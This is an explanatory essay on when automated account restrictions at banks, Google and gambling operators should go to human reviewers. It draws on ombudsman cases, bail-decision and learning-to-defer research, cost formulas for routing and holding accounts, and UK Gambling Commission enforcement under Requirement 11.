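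The mother explained on the appeal form what her son had done, but Google repeatedly turned her down. Its support agents wrote that the video broke the rules even if it was a child's oblivious act. By then the company knew what had happened and why, so the remaining question was whether a rule against child sexual exploitation called for closing her account over a child's prank.

Dave Willner, who worked on safety at several large technology companies, argued that Google was in a difficult position. Paedophiles collect pictures that parents took innocently, so even an innocent video can do harm once it is online. That risk is a strong reason to delete the video, since deletion protects the boy whoever uploaded it, but a much weaker reason to lock his mother out of her email. Google restored the account the day after a New York Times reporter asked about it, more than a month into the dispute,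 and said it understood that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

Google had already seen a very similar case. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a New York Times article about a nine-year-old who used his mother's old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. His mother waited four months to get her account back. According to the article, Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts under these rules in 2021. At that volume, even odd cases recur. Once a firm has seen one, it can write an exception for software to apply, such as deleting a young child's own video and warning the parent, but a person still has to decide cases that no one anticipated.

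### Which gaps would more data close?

AI models can now read a contract of sale, compare it with a deposit and ask the customer about anything that doesn't match. A machine can therefore get much of the context it lacks, provided the firm lets it ask and lets the answer change the outcome.

| Missing context | What could supply it | What might stay unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Sale papers, a corrected business label, an answer from the customer | Whether the papers are genuine |
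| The purpose of an act | Messages with a doctor, the words spoken over an image | Whether the stated purpose is the real one |
| Relationships | A power of attorney, years of payments between relatives | Whether the customer is acting freely |
| The likely loss | Wages and rent in the record, a question about other accounts | How much hardship the suspicion justifies |
| The fit of the rule | Earlier cases and the firm's stated aims | Whether to make an exception |

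Some of the best recent evidence on what records leave out comes from bail hearings. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require a secured bond backed by money. For each magistrate, the researchers built a set of simple decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as age and past warrants. Each tree predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as any such tree could. About 18% of the rulings did not match the prediction of any tree in the magistrate's set.

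The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of 100 of these puzzling rulings and traced every one to a flaw or gap in the data. Some forms had contradictory boxes ticked. Some magistrates knew about charges or time in custody in another county, which the database did not cover. Others relied on details from the hearing, such as how violent an assault had been, while the database recorded only the type of crime.

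Better records could close much of this gap. A clerk can correct a form, counties can share files, and courts can record the severity of an assault if magistrates state it consistently. Andrade's wrong label is the same kind of error as a wrongly ticked box. But the study is a limited guide to bank accounts. It tested whether a tree could predict a ruling, which may still be a bad one. It also relied on the reasons that magistrates wrote down, which are unlikely to mention prejudice. And a database can store the kind of details that came from the hearing only after someone has drawn them out, as a prosecutor and a public defender did by speaking before the magistrate ruled.

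There seems to be little published evidence on how well AI systems draw out this context from customers with restricted accounts. The cases suggest that a system could easily have read Mrs R's sale papers and asked the Oxfordshire couple for their completion date, which might have shortened both restrictions.

Other cases would be harder even for a very capable model. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5750352*, just under £40,000 arrived in a man's Barclays account in January 2024, and the bank asked him to prove that the money was his. He said it came from a car he had sold to a dealer four months earlier for just over £64,000. The money had first gone to another bank, which had since closed his account. A model could read a receipt for the car in seconds, but the receipt would not match the sum that arrived, and the other bank might not be allowed to say why it had closed the account.

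If a bank accepts a certain document, criminals will learn to forge it. Human reviewers face this problem too, and a model may well be better at spotting a forgery. But someone may need to go beyond the conversation with the customer and phone the dealer, solicitor or clinic to verify the document, which takes time and sometimes requires the customer's permission.

Privacy also limits how much context software can use. The police in San Francisco obtained a warrant for Mark's searches, location history, messages and photographs. Software that read all of that for every flagged customer could clear some innocent parents, but it would also search the private lives of many other people. More data can also raise new suspicions. When Google's reviewers looked through the rest of Mark's account, they found the video of a child in bed, which was another private moment they had no explanation for.

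The bank wanted to know whether Mrs A was giving her money away freely, and no file could have established that. The bank had to hear the answer from her, somewhere she could speak openly, because her sons had an interest in it. A machine could ask her the question, but it would also need information about who else was in the room.

The machine's lack of information about the customer's likely loss is perhaps the easiest gap to narrow, because the bank often already holds much of that information. Software could check whether an account receives wages before freezing it, and leave the customer enough to live on. How much hardship a given suspicion justifies is a value judgement, and people at the bank are responsible for it whether they set a policy in advance or leave the decision to someone who knows the case.

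### Reviewers with the same screen

A human reviewer adds context only if they can get information that the software did not have. Roberts's *Banks are dumping more customers without any warning* quotes a former insider at a US bank, who described account closures to The New York Times as "all just numbers on a screen". The insider said that nobody in the process stops to notice that the customer is a single mother with a babysitting business. If the software flags her payments from several families, a reviewer who sees only those payments will find them suspicious too.

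Helen Marsh's first reviewer was in that position. The reviewer on Tuesday had the receipt for the van, but may have been no wiser or more careful than the first.

Having many reviewers does not solve this. Jacques Sudre, the chief compliance officer of La Banque Postale in France, told AlgorithmWatch that 17,000 to 20,000 people in Paris alone assess automated compliance alerts, and argued that they protect customers and reduce errors. Whether they do depends on what they can find out and what happens to them if they clear the wrong person. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, said that investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they fear blame if money laundering later comes to light. That fear gives an investigator with little information good reason to leave the restriction in place.

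Sometimes a bank's staff have the context but cannot act on it. By Mrs R's account, branch staff at HSBC had seen the papers for her cash. They could not lift the block themselves. During the block she waited three hours in a branch, and staff then put her through to a team that does not take calls from customers. The team hung up. The Oxfordshire couple had a similar problem at Revolut, where call centre staff could do little to speed up the review or report on its progress.

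The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4919193* describes how a delay at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2022 led a customer, Mrs W, to lose a property abroad. She had paid a deposit and asked RBS to send the balance of the $270,000 price. The bank had blocked her account for a review, and the ombudsman accepted the block. But the review then stalled for at least two weeks while RBS appeared to be waiting for her relationship manager to act, and for at least some of that time the bank knew why she needed the money. The seller extended the deadline twice, but Mrs W lost the property on 10 June, three days before RBS unblocked her account. RBS had to refund her deposit of £8,198.74 with interest and pay her £1,000 for the distress. The bank needed someone with the authority to release the money to read the information it already had, rather than a better model or another document.

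### Binns's case for human judgement

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist then at Oxford, offers a reason for involving people that would hold even if a firm's records were complete. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each person on their own qualities and circumstances rather than on generalisations about other people. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

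On this argument, a machine learning model cannot provide it, because the model works by generalising. It gives the same score to everyone with the same features. Extra features make the groups smaller, but each customer's result still depends on how earlier, similar customers behaved. A criminal who moved stolen money the way Helen Marsh moved her own money would get the same score as her.

A person can ask about the van and take into account something nobody listed beforehand, such as a recent death in the family. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

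*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people perceive automated decisions, in which participants raised concerns about generalisation, arbitrariness and indignity. These findings help explain why a customer may resent a correct decision by software, but they don't show that a person would decide better.

The argument is harder to apply to newer AI systems. Binns was mainly concerned with models that take a fixed set of features, whereas a language model can read whatever Helen Marsh chooses to write about her father and his van. It still relies on patterns it learned from other people's words, but a human reviewer also generalises from other cases, accepting a receipt partly because most receipts of that kind have turned out to be genuine. If generalising from other cases is unjust in itself, human review is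 open to the same objection.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), written in response to the spread of chatbots that can simulate reasoning, argues that in many cases a person should have to give the reasons for an official decision and respond to the applicant's arguments. Watkins argued that the rule was never meant for a child's prank, and Google's human agents answered by repeating the rule. Their replies did not help her because she needed someone who was able to accept her argument or explain why it failed.

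Binns's case therefore seems strongest when someone has to take responsibility for a judgement about hardship, exceptions or the purpose of a rule, and weakest when only a receipt is missing.

The most damaging reply is that people are inconsistent. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier rulings 76% of the time but with one another only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing. One pair of magistrates had decision patterns that diverged in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, race was among the 15 most useful variables for predicting their rulings. This is a reason to check for prejudice but does not prove it, since race can be correlated with other things that influenced a ruling.

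Some of the disagreement may come from the same gaps in the data, because two cases that look alike in a database can differ in the courtroom. The researchers tried to limit this by removing the rulings that no tree could predict, though some hidden differences probably remained. Even so, a customer who asks for a human decision may get whichever reviewer opens the file. One might accept a photograph of the van's papers, and another might insist on a statement from the buyer's bank. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that European law has embraced such a right, although no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

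Binns accepts much of this. The 2022 paper treats consistency and non-discrimination as separate parts of justice that a firm has to reconcile with attention to the individual, and warns that applying human judgement unevenly can create its own inequities. A system that gives only some customers a careful hearing is fairer only to those customers.

Customers who can explain themselves well are likely to benefit more from discretion. Mrs A's son wrote to the bank, pursued her complaint and took it to a final decision. Watkins and the Oxfordshire couple got their accounts back after newspapers intervened, and EFF pointed out that both fathers in the photographs case had at least felt able to talk to a reporter.

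A firm can reduce the advantage by asking everyone the same plain questions and accepting the same kinds of proof. That makes the process more consistent, but also more like a rule. A standard form would not have given Mrs A a conversation without her sons. Some customers need a translator, a longer deadline or a private room before they can explain anything, and a reviewer who waits for a well-written appeal will rarely hear from them.

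## Which cases should be sent to a person?

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts and criminals misuse 1,000 of them. The bank's software catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 900 misused accounts and 4,995 honest ones, or 5,895 in all, so its precision is about 15%. At ten minutes each, reviewing every flag would take about 980 hours, which is a week's work for 28 people.

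Precision is low here because criminals misuse only one in a thousand accounts (the base rate). If they misused 10,000 accounts, the same software would flag 13,950 accounts, and about 65% of those flags would be correct. To estimate how many flags will be wrong, a bank needs to know the base rate as well as how often its software makes each kind of error.

Payment fraud is rarer still. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, where banks accept fraud claims on about one transaction in 18,000. Their scoring model was very good at ranking fraudulent payments above honest ones. Even so, under one of the policies they tested, only about 6% of the payments held for review came from a fraud victim. (The rest included some criminals passing stolen money on.)

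### What a review must save

A routing rule determines which cases the software settles and which go to a person. A simple one compares the expected losses from restricting the account, leaving it alone, and sending it to a reviewer. Let p be the probability that someone is misusing the account, H the harm of restricting an honest customer, M the loss from leaving misuse alone, and c the cost of a review. Let a be the share of honest customers the reviewer wrongly restricts, and b the share of misuse the reviewer misses.

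| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the account open | pM |
| Restrict it | (1 − p)H |
| Ask a reviewer | c + (1 − p)aH + pbM |

Let p be the probability that an account breaks the rules, c the cost of a review, H the cost of restricting a legitimate account, and M the cost of leaving a rule-breaking account open. Reviewers wrongly restrict a fraction a of legitimate accounts and wrongly leave open a fraction b of rule-breaking ones. On average, review is cheaper than leaving the account open when p is above (c + aH) / ((1 − b)M + aH), and cheaper than restricting it when p is below ((1 − a)H − c) / ((1 − a)H + bM). A case should be sent to a person when p is between these two values.

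Suppose a freeze costs an honest customer £400, misuse costs £1,000 and a review costs £10. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly restricts 10% of honest customers and misses 20% of misuse. Review is the cheapest choice when p, the probability of misuse, is between about 0.06 and 0.63. Below that range the bank should leave the account open, and above it the software should freeze the account automatically.

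The average flagged account in the opening example has a p of 0.15, so it should go to a reviewer. Freezing all 5,895 accounts would cost about £2 million, compared with £900,000 for leaving them open and about £439,000 for reviewing them. The reviewers would still freeze the accounts of about 500 honest customers along with 720 misused accounts, so about four in ten frozen accounts would belong to honest customers.

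A closure does more harm than a freeze. If it raises H to £4,000, the range for review becomes about 0.34 to 0.94. The bank now needs much stronger evidence before it lets software close an account alone. The lower limit has also risen above the average flagged account. The bank should leave that account open without a review, because a reviewer who wrongly closes one honest account in ten would do more harm than the misuse. This holds only if the bank has no restriction other than closure. With a narrower option, such as a hold on a single payment, H is smaller and the bank can act on weaker evidence.

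A reviewer who always agrees to restrict has an a of 1 and a b of 0. The cost of review is then c + (1 − p)H, which is £10 more than the cost of restricting the account without review, whatever the value of p. The customer gets the same result slightly later, although the bank can say that a person reviewed the case.

Less extreme reviewers can be nearly as useless. A review can save the most when leaving the account open and restricting it would cost the same, at p = H / (H + M). Unless c is less than (1 − a − b) × HM / (H + M), review is not worthwhile at any value of p. In the freeze example, the bank could pay up to £200 for a review by its fairly accurate reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly restricts half of the honest customers and misses 45% of the misuse would be worth paying £10 for only when p is between 0.28 and 0.29.

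The results depend on who sets the values in the formulas. A bank might count only its own cost of handling a complaint, perhaps £20, as the harm of a wrongful freeze, which leaves out almost everything the customer loses. Under the same formulas, it would then freeze every account with a p above about 0.04 without review.

Firms can also decide how much weight to give each kind of error without discussing it. In *FiFAR*, an experiment on bank account applications, Alves and colleagues chose the threshold first and then worked out what weights would justify it. Those weights treat turning away an honest applicant as about a nineteenth as harmful as accepting a fraudster. The researchers also point out that a wrongly rejected person may be unable to open an account or get credit, so a nineteenth seems rather low.

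### The reject option

The reject option is a model's ability to decline to decide a case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to each mistake and c to each case the model declines, and the model should decline whenever p is between c and 1 − c. The cost rule above reduces to Chow's if H and M are both 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake.

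*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for declining to decide and 1 for an error, so the model declines when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. A bank therefore doesn't need an exact probability for every account, but its estimates must be accurate near the two limits. If accounts scored at 0.9 actually have a one in three chance of misuse, the software will restrict customers whose cases should have gone to a person.

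When a model sends more cases to people, its remaining decisions become more accurate, but people have more work to do. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of cases that the model decides. A firm can make its software look accurate by having it decide only the easy cases, so the accuracy figure means little unless the firm also reports coverage.

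### Learning to defer

Chow's rule selects cases for review based only on how uncertain the model is. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* why this can waste a reviewer's time. Some cases that are hard for the model are just as hard for people. The reviewer might do more good on a case that is slightly easier for the model but much easier for a person.

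Learning to defer is a family of methods that train on past decisions by both the model and people, try to predict which is more likely to get each case right, and assign the case accordingly. In the cost rule, a and b then vary from case to case, and the system has to estimate them.

The original method, from 2018, trains the model and the routing system together, so that the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues object that this makes the model useless for advising analysts on the cases it hands over, or for handling those cases when analysts are away. The method also needs a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts may see only about 5% of cases, the difficult ones.

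Alves and colleagues built FiFAR partly to test such methods under more realistic conditions. They created 50 synthetic analysts, each a formula that reverses the correct answer with a probability that depends on the details of the application and often on the model's score. Some of the analysts depend heavily on the score, some depend on only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

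The researchers compared three routing methods in 300 scenarios, which differed in how many cases the team could take, how many analysts were absent and which kinds of analyst were on the team. The simplest method automatically rejected the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. The other two used a model of each analyst's past mistakes to choose which analyst got each case.

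With a mixed team, the simplest method did best in every reported set of conditions. Its mistakes, weighted by seriousness, averaged between 746 and 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the other two methods and 918 for the model alone. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained too little fraud to show which analysts were good at spotting it. The more elaborate of the other two methods did better than random assignment when all the analysts on the team had simpler habits, which probably made their mistakes easier to predict.

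The analysts who relied on the score made about as many mistakes overall as the standard analysts. But under the simplest method they cut the model's cost by only about 11%, compared with about 20% for the standard analysts, probably because they made mistakes on many of the same cases as the model. A reviewer helps most by correctly deciding the cases the software gets wrong, which a bank could overlook if it hires reviewers for their accuracy alone.

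*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that assigns a whole batch of cases at once. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, a system that considers cases one by one will send them all to that analyst. DeCCaF gives each analyst a quota and searches for the allocation that makes correct decisions most likely across the batch. The best analyst then gets the cases that colleagues would probably get wrong. DeCCaF can also learn from ordinary work records, in which only one analyst has decided each case.

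The test divided flagged applications about equally among nine synthetic analysts and a model. It covered six scenarios, combining two flagging rates with three relative weightings of the two kinds of mistake, and ran 25 trials of each. In one typical scenario, the weighted total of mistakes per 100 cases was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the model alone. DeCCaF clearly beat random assignment in five scenarios but did no better in the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest applicant carried very little weight.

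Neither experiment can show that human review works. The researchers generated the synthetic analysts' decisions from the correct answers, so they chose in advance how accurate the analysts would be. For DeCCaF, they also required every analyst to do better on average than a rule that rejects all flagged applications, which real reviewers might fail to do. Synthetic analysts also cannot phone an applicant to ask about a payment. The results are useful for comparing ways to divide work among analysts who are already assumed to be useful. Alves and colleagues say that a firm would need data on its own staff before using such a system.

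### When reviewers run out of time

A quota fixes an analyst's workload, but a real queue can grow. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the cost of sending a case to a person depend on how many are already waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's performance as changing with the number of cases they have handled. This means c, a and b in the cost rule can all change during a shift, so an account that is worth reviewing in the morning may not be worth reviewing by late afternoon.

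A routing rule that ignores the queue can let many suspicious payments through without a review. On Pix, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment goes through. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, about 2% of held payments went through without a review with a fixed threshold and six analysts. With three analysts, 77% did, but a rule that raised the threshold as the queue grew kept the figure to 12%.

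The fixed rule also blocked the highest-scoring payments automatically. With the full team of six analysts, it lost 12% of the victims' money, while the rule that followed the queue lost 22%. With three analysts, both lost a little under a third. Matching shifts to the busy hours cut the share of unreviewed payments from 52% to 2%, with no extra hours of work.

In the simulation with a full team, 404 honest payments were refused under the fixed rule. Analysts refused 361 of them, and the automatic block refused the other 43. The analysts wrongly refused just 3% of the honest payments they reviewed, but they reviewed a great many. The simulation assumes the 3%, the time each review takes and the share of fraud that analysts catch, so the counts can't be applied to a real team. They do show how a small error rate can lead to many wrong refusals when most flagged payments are honest. How much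 a customer loses while a case waits is a separate problem, which depends on whether the restriction comes before the review.

### What a confident score can miss

Suppose 100 accounts show the same pattern as Helen Marsh's, and 90 belong to criminals and 10 to people who have just sold something. The model correctly gives every account a high score of 0.9, because 90% of the accounts in the group belong to criminals.

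With the costs from the freeze example, the software would freeze all 100 accounts without review, because the model's probability of 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.63. Ten of those accounts belong to honest customers, each of whom could settle the matter with a receipt. The receipts were not in the record, so they could not lower the model's probability.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot reliably separate the possible answers, sometimes because a feature that would do so is missing. More examples of the same kind won't help. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier's score cannot be used to detect novelty, because the classifier has learned only how the features relate to the answer and can give a novel case a very confident score.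 The firm therefore needs a second model that learns what normal cases look like.

Neither check would flag Helen Marsh's account. It would not look ambiguous, since nine out of ten accounts like it belong to criminals, and it would not look new, since the bank has seen the pattern many times. The same problem occurs with low scores. A customer who makes a routine-looking payment under threat from a partner may get a score near zero, and sending more uncertain cases to reviewers would not catch that payment.

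The bank can choose cases better by considering what a reviewer could find out. Suppose reviewers can ask for a receipt, and this cuts both of their error rates to 2%. The range for review then widens to between about 0.02 and 0.93, and all 100 accounts should go to a person. Without new information, reviewers can't tell the ten from the 90, so the bank would pay for 100 reviews and gain nothing. If the bank records which documents changed a reviewer's decision, it can learn which kinds of flag are worth asking the customer about.

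### Uncertainty, severity, vulnerability and chance

Firms can choose cases for review on several grounds, and each finds different mistakes.

| Routing by | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Cases where the recorded signals conflict | Confident decisions that lack a decisive fact |
| Severity | Confident decisions with a great deal at stake | Small losses spread over many customers |
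| Customer vulnerability | Ordinary restrictions that would hit one person hard | Harm to customers whose difficulties the firm doesn't know about |
| Random sample | Any kind, roughly in proportion to how common it is | Most individual mistakes, since few cases get a review |

If reviewers have time for only some of the cases, they should start where the choice between acting and waiting is closest. Those are not always the cases with scores near 0.5, which routing by uncertainty usually favours. In the freeze example, a review saves about £190 when p is 0.29 but only £70 when p is 0.5. Misuse costs more than a wrongful freeze, so at 0.5 the bank already has good reason to freeze the account.

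Routing by severity sends a person the decisions with the largest possible losses, such as all closures or all large payments. This can matter even if the software makes few mistakes. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) tested automatic approval on three sets of past transactions. In a set of European card payments, fraud's share of the money the software approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved, so a bank that counted only the mistakes would have underestimated the loss.

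If the figures are right, requiring a review before every closure will sometimes raise costs. When p is 0.97, the expected cost is £120 for closing the account and £216 for a review, mostly because the reviewer would clear a fifth of the criminals. A bank may still have serious reasons to require a review. It may doubt its software's estimate of 0.97, or think customers are owed a person's judgement before they lose an account.

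H depends on how vulnerable the customer is. A freeze might cost £400 for a customer with savings elsewhere and £4,000 for one who will miss the rent. If p is 0.7, the software should freeze the first customer's account without a review and send the second customer's to a person. If p is 0.2, a reviewer should look at the first account, and the bank should leave the second open. A vulnerable customer's case therefore doesn't always need more review, because sometimes the suspicion is too weak to justify risking a freeze.

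For other customers, H and M are both larger. For example, an elderly man may be about to pay either a care home or a scammer. He could lose his place at the home if the bank blocks a genuine payment, or his savings if it allows a fraudulent one. If H and M are both ten times as large as in the first example, the range for review barely changes and runs from about 0.05 to 0.64. But the most that a review can save rises from £190 to nearly £2,000, so a bank with too few reviewers should review such cases first.

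The cost rule needs a correction when a restriction is meant to protect the customer, because the restriction can do harm even if the suspicion is right. A freeze that saves a scam victim's money can also leave the victim unable to pay bills. If an operator closes a gambler's account, the gambler may move to an unlicensed site. The rule so far does not include this kind of harm, and leaving it out may be fair when the customer is a criminal.

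A justified restriction can also harm the person it protects. If K is that harm, the bank or operator should replace M with M − K throughout, because it gains only the difference by acting. With a K of £500, the range for review in the freeze example rises from 0.06–0.63 to about 0.11–0.76, so the firm should leave more accounts alone and require stronger evidence before it lets software act without a person. A milder restriction that lowers both H and K may do more good than a better reviewer.

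A firm can send cases to a person based on vulnerability only if it knows which customers are vulnerable. A bank's records may not reveal illness, grief or a controlling relative, and some customers would rather not tell their bank. The software may therefore not distinguish the customers with the most to lose from everyone else.

A random sample doesn't depend on where the firm thinks its mistakes are. If the bank in the opening example reviewed 300 of its 5,895 flags, chosen at random, it would expect to find about 254 honest customers and 46 misused accounts. The review would help few of the flagged honest customers, but it would give the bank a good estimate of its flags' precision if the reviewers were careful enough to find the truth.

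Without such a sample, a firm has to judge its software by records the software helped create. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem. If a shop declines a purchase, it never learns whether the purchase was fraudulent. Similarly, a bank that freezes every high-scoring account and hears from few of the customers may conclude that nearly all of them were guilty.

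Deng would let software act alone only where random audits support it. The firm sets an error limit, such as that at most 5% of the customers it blocks are honest, and checks a random sample of past cases whose outcomes it now knows. If the sample shows with enough confidence that the software stays within the limit for a range of scores, the firm may automate decisions in that range. People decide all other cases. In the simplest version, 59 audited blocks without a mistake would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of blocks are wrong. Deng's method needs more evidence because it tests many thresholds and repeats the test over time.

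In all three sets of past transactions, the audits supported automatic approval of many cases. They supported automatic blocking in only one, a set of cryptocurrency transactions. In the other two, there was too little evidence to show that the decisions to block were correct, though they may have been. Many firms let software block accounts without such evidence until someone proves that it makes too many mistakes.

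Audits also take up reviewers' time. In one set of online shopping payments, people had to review 27% of all cases when the firm audited 5% of them, 23% when it audited 10%, and 38% when it audited 30%. The firm could not justify automating much if it audited too few cases, and auditing too many used up the time that automation had saved.

Old audits also become less useful as customers and criminals change their habits. Deng proves that past results cannot guarantee the current error rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast things change. For the shopping payments, the method automated 84% of cases assuming no change, but only 5% when it allowed the error rate to rise each day by a fortieth of its permitted limit.

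Random review is a poor way to find the misuse that software misses. In the opening example, 100 misused accounts remain among the 994,105 that the software didn't flag. To find one, reviewers would have to examine about 9,900 accounts, which would take more than 1,600 hours. A victim's complaint will usually reveal the misuse sooner.

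## Should a person look before or after the account is restricted?

When software sends a case to a person, the account is either open or restricted until that person gets to it. If it stays open, a customer in trouble can keep losing money. If the firm restricts it first, an honest customer cannot use it until the review ends.

Britain's Gambling Commission has decided that software should act first in online gambling. Under Requirement 11 of its code on customer interaction (social responsibility code 3.4.3), operators must use automated processes to act promptly on strong signs of harm. They must also review each customer's case manually and let customers contest any automated decision that affects them.

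### Two readings of Requirement 11

The requirement took effect in September 2022. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* gives the reasons for it. Many operators had taken every customer through the same steps, often starting with an email, however serious the signs of harm were. The Commission concluded that some signs call for an immediate automated response. It added the duty of manual review after considering data protection law, which gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone.

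The formal guidance, in force since 31 October 2023, limits manual review to decisions that customers contest. Operators must tell customers when software alone has made a decision that significantly affects them, so that they can object.

The Gambling Commission consulted on both approaches. Some respondents objected that reviewing every case would be expensive and went beyond data protection law. One argument was that if a person reviewed every case, no decision would be fully automated, so customers would lose their legal right to challenge it. Others thought staff should review automated restrictions even when customers do not object. The Commission chose to require a review only of contested decisions, explaining that the guidance should help operators comply with data protection law and follow good practice. It left the wording of the code unchanged.

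Gambling lawyers have generally accepted the narrower duty. The law firm Wiggin, in *Updating the Remote Customer Interaction Guidance*, called it a sensible alternative but found the Commission's treatment of data protection muddled. Whyte (2023), in *Revised remote customer interaction guidance comes into effect*, tells operators they need a manual review only when a customer contests the decision.

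Another paragraph of the guidance complicates this by allowing an immediate block to stay in place until the operator takes a final action "following consideration by a member of staff". That seems to mean that someone must look at every immediate block, whether or not the customer objects. The two paragraphs are consistent if this one covers temporary blocks and the other covers final decisions by software. But then operators would owe customers less human review when software makes the final decision than when it only imposes a temporary block. Operators can avoid this odd result by treating every automated block as temporary.

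### From an immediate block to a final action

Suppose a customer who has lost four deposits since midnight makes a fifth at 3 a.m. The software can block all gambling, block further deposits or set a deposit limit. In the morning an employee reads the account history, phones the customer and decides what to do in the longer term. The employee can keep the block, set a spending limit, enforce a break or close the account.

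At 3 a.m., the software only has to determine whether the customer should be able to lose more money before an employee is available to talk. The employee has to work out what would help over the following months, which requires knowing much more about the customer.

Under the Gambling Commission guidance, operators must give customers the same protection at night and at weekends as during the day. If staff have trouble reaching a customer, the operator can suspend the account until they make contact. One of the mildest actions the guidance lists is a backstop limit, which caps spending while the operator carries out checks. An operator can therefore limit an account before finishing its checks, without blocking it completely.

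### What the regulator has penalised

Between March 2025 and August 2026, the Gambling Commission published at least seven settlements that included a breach of Requirement 11. In six, automated action was missing or came too late. The Commission's *NetBet Enterprises Limited Public Statement* (2025) describes the seventh, in which the operator's policies did not explain how customers would learn about automated decisions or their right to contest them. The Commission did not fault any operator in these seven settlements for failing to review an automated block or for keeping one too long.

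The gambling operator QuinnBet had a policy of suspending accounts immediately when it saw strong signs of harm, but its staff reviewed and suspended the accounts by hand. According to the Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026), most warning signs went into a report that staff received the next morning. After a large win, one customer staked more than £215,000 in a day before the betting appeared in the report. QuinnBet paid £609,104 for this and other failings.

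The Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) describes a case in which a person reviewed a customer's account but did not restrict it. The customer had passed a deposit threshold at Petfre, the company behind Betfred's website. Petfre contacted the customer and decided to do nothing further, and the customer then deposited and lost another £17,900 within 24 hours. After Petfre's system flagged an account for review, it would not flag that account again for seven days, so a review could leave a customer less protected than before.

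Paddy Power and Betfair paid a total of £2 million in December 2025. According to the Gambling Commission's *Paddy Power Betfair Public Statement* (2025), the companies had not considered immediately blocking customers who spent quickly or often gambled for long periods overnight, and keeping the block in place until staff could speak to them. Flutter, which owns both brands, replied that nothing suggested these customers had come to harm and that most of its checks now run in real time, as reported in Hargreaves Lansdown's *Paddy Power, Betfair ordered to pay 2m by gambling watchdog*. A large loss doesn't prove harm, since some customers can afford it, but the companies could not have known which ones without checking.

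Operators also decide which signs count as strong, so an operator that defines them narrowly can comply with its own policy and still block almost nobody. Wiggin predicted that this discretion would lead to large differences in protection. Maple International Ventures had no adequate definition of strong signs and no automated action linked to one, according to a collection of public statements from the Gambling Commission (2026). At Octopus Game, the only automatic controls were financial limits, which could not respond to behaviour such as a very long session (Gambling Commission, *Octopus Game Limited Public Statement*, 2026).

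Gambling operators have a financial reason to wait to restrict an account, since they profit from the customer's losses in the meantime. This makes the demand for automated action more reasonable in gambling than in a business that shares the customer's losses.

### When to hold an account during a review

Here p is again the probability of misuse or, in gambling, of harm to the customer. The harm per hour is m if the account stays open, and h if the account of a customer who is fine is held. If the review takes T hours, the expected harm is pmT from leaving the account open and (1 − p)hT from holding it.

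The cost of the review and the reviewer's later mistakes are the same in both cases, so they do not affect the choice. T appears on both sides and cancels out. The firm should hold the account during the review when

pm > (1 − p)h, or equivalently p > h / (h + m).

If m is £50 and h is £5, the firm should hold the account when p is above about 9%. If h rises to £100, p has to be above about 67%. The lower threshold is closer to right for most gamblers, who lose an evening's entertainment if the operator wrongly blocks them but can still spend the money in their bank accounts. The higher one might apply to someone whose bank freezes their only account on the day the rent is due.

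Petfre's customer lost an average of almost £750 an hour. If all of that counted as harm and h was £5, a probability of less than 1% would have justified a block. The estimate is crude, but m was so much larger than h that a very rough value of p would have been enough.

This calculation determines only what should happen to the account while the case waits, whereas the general cost rule for routing determines whether the case is worth a person's time. An account can therefore be worth both holding and reviewing, even if the evidence is far too weak to close it.

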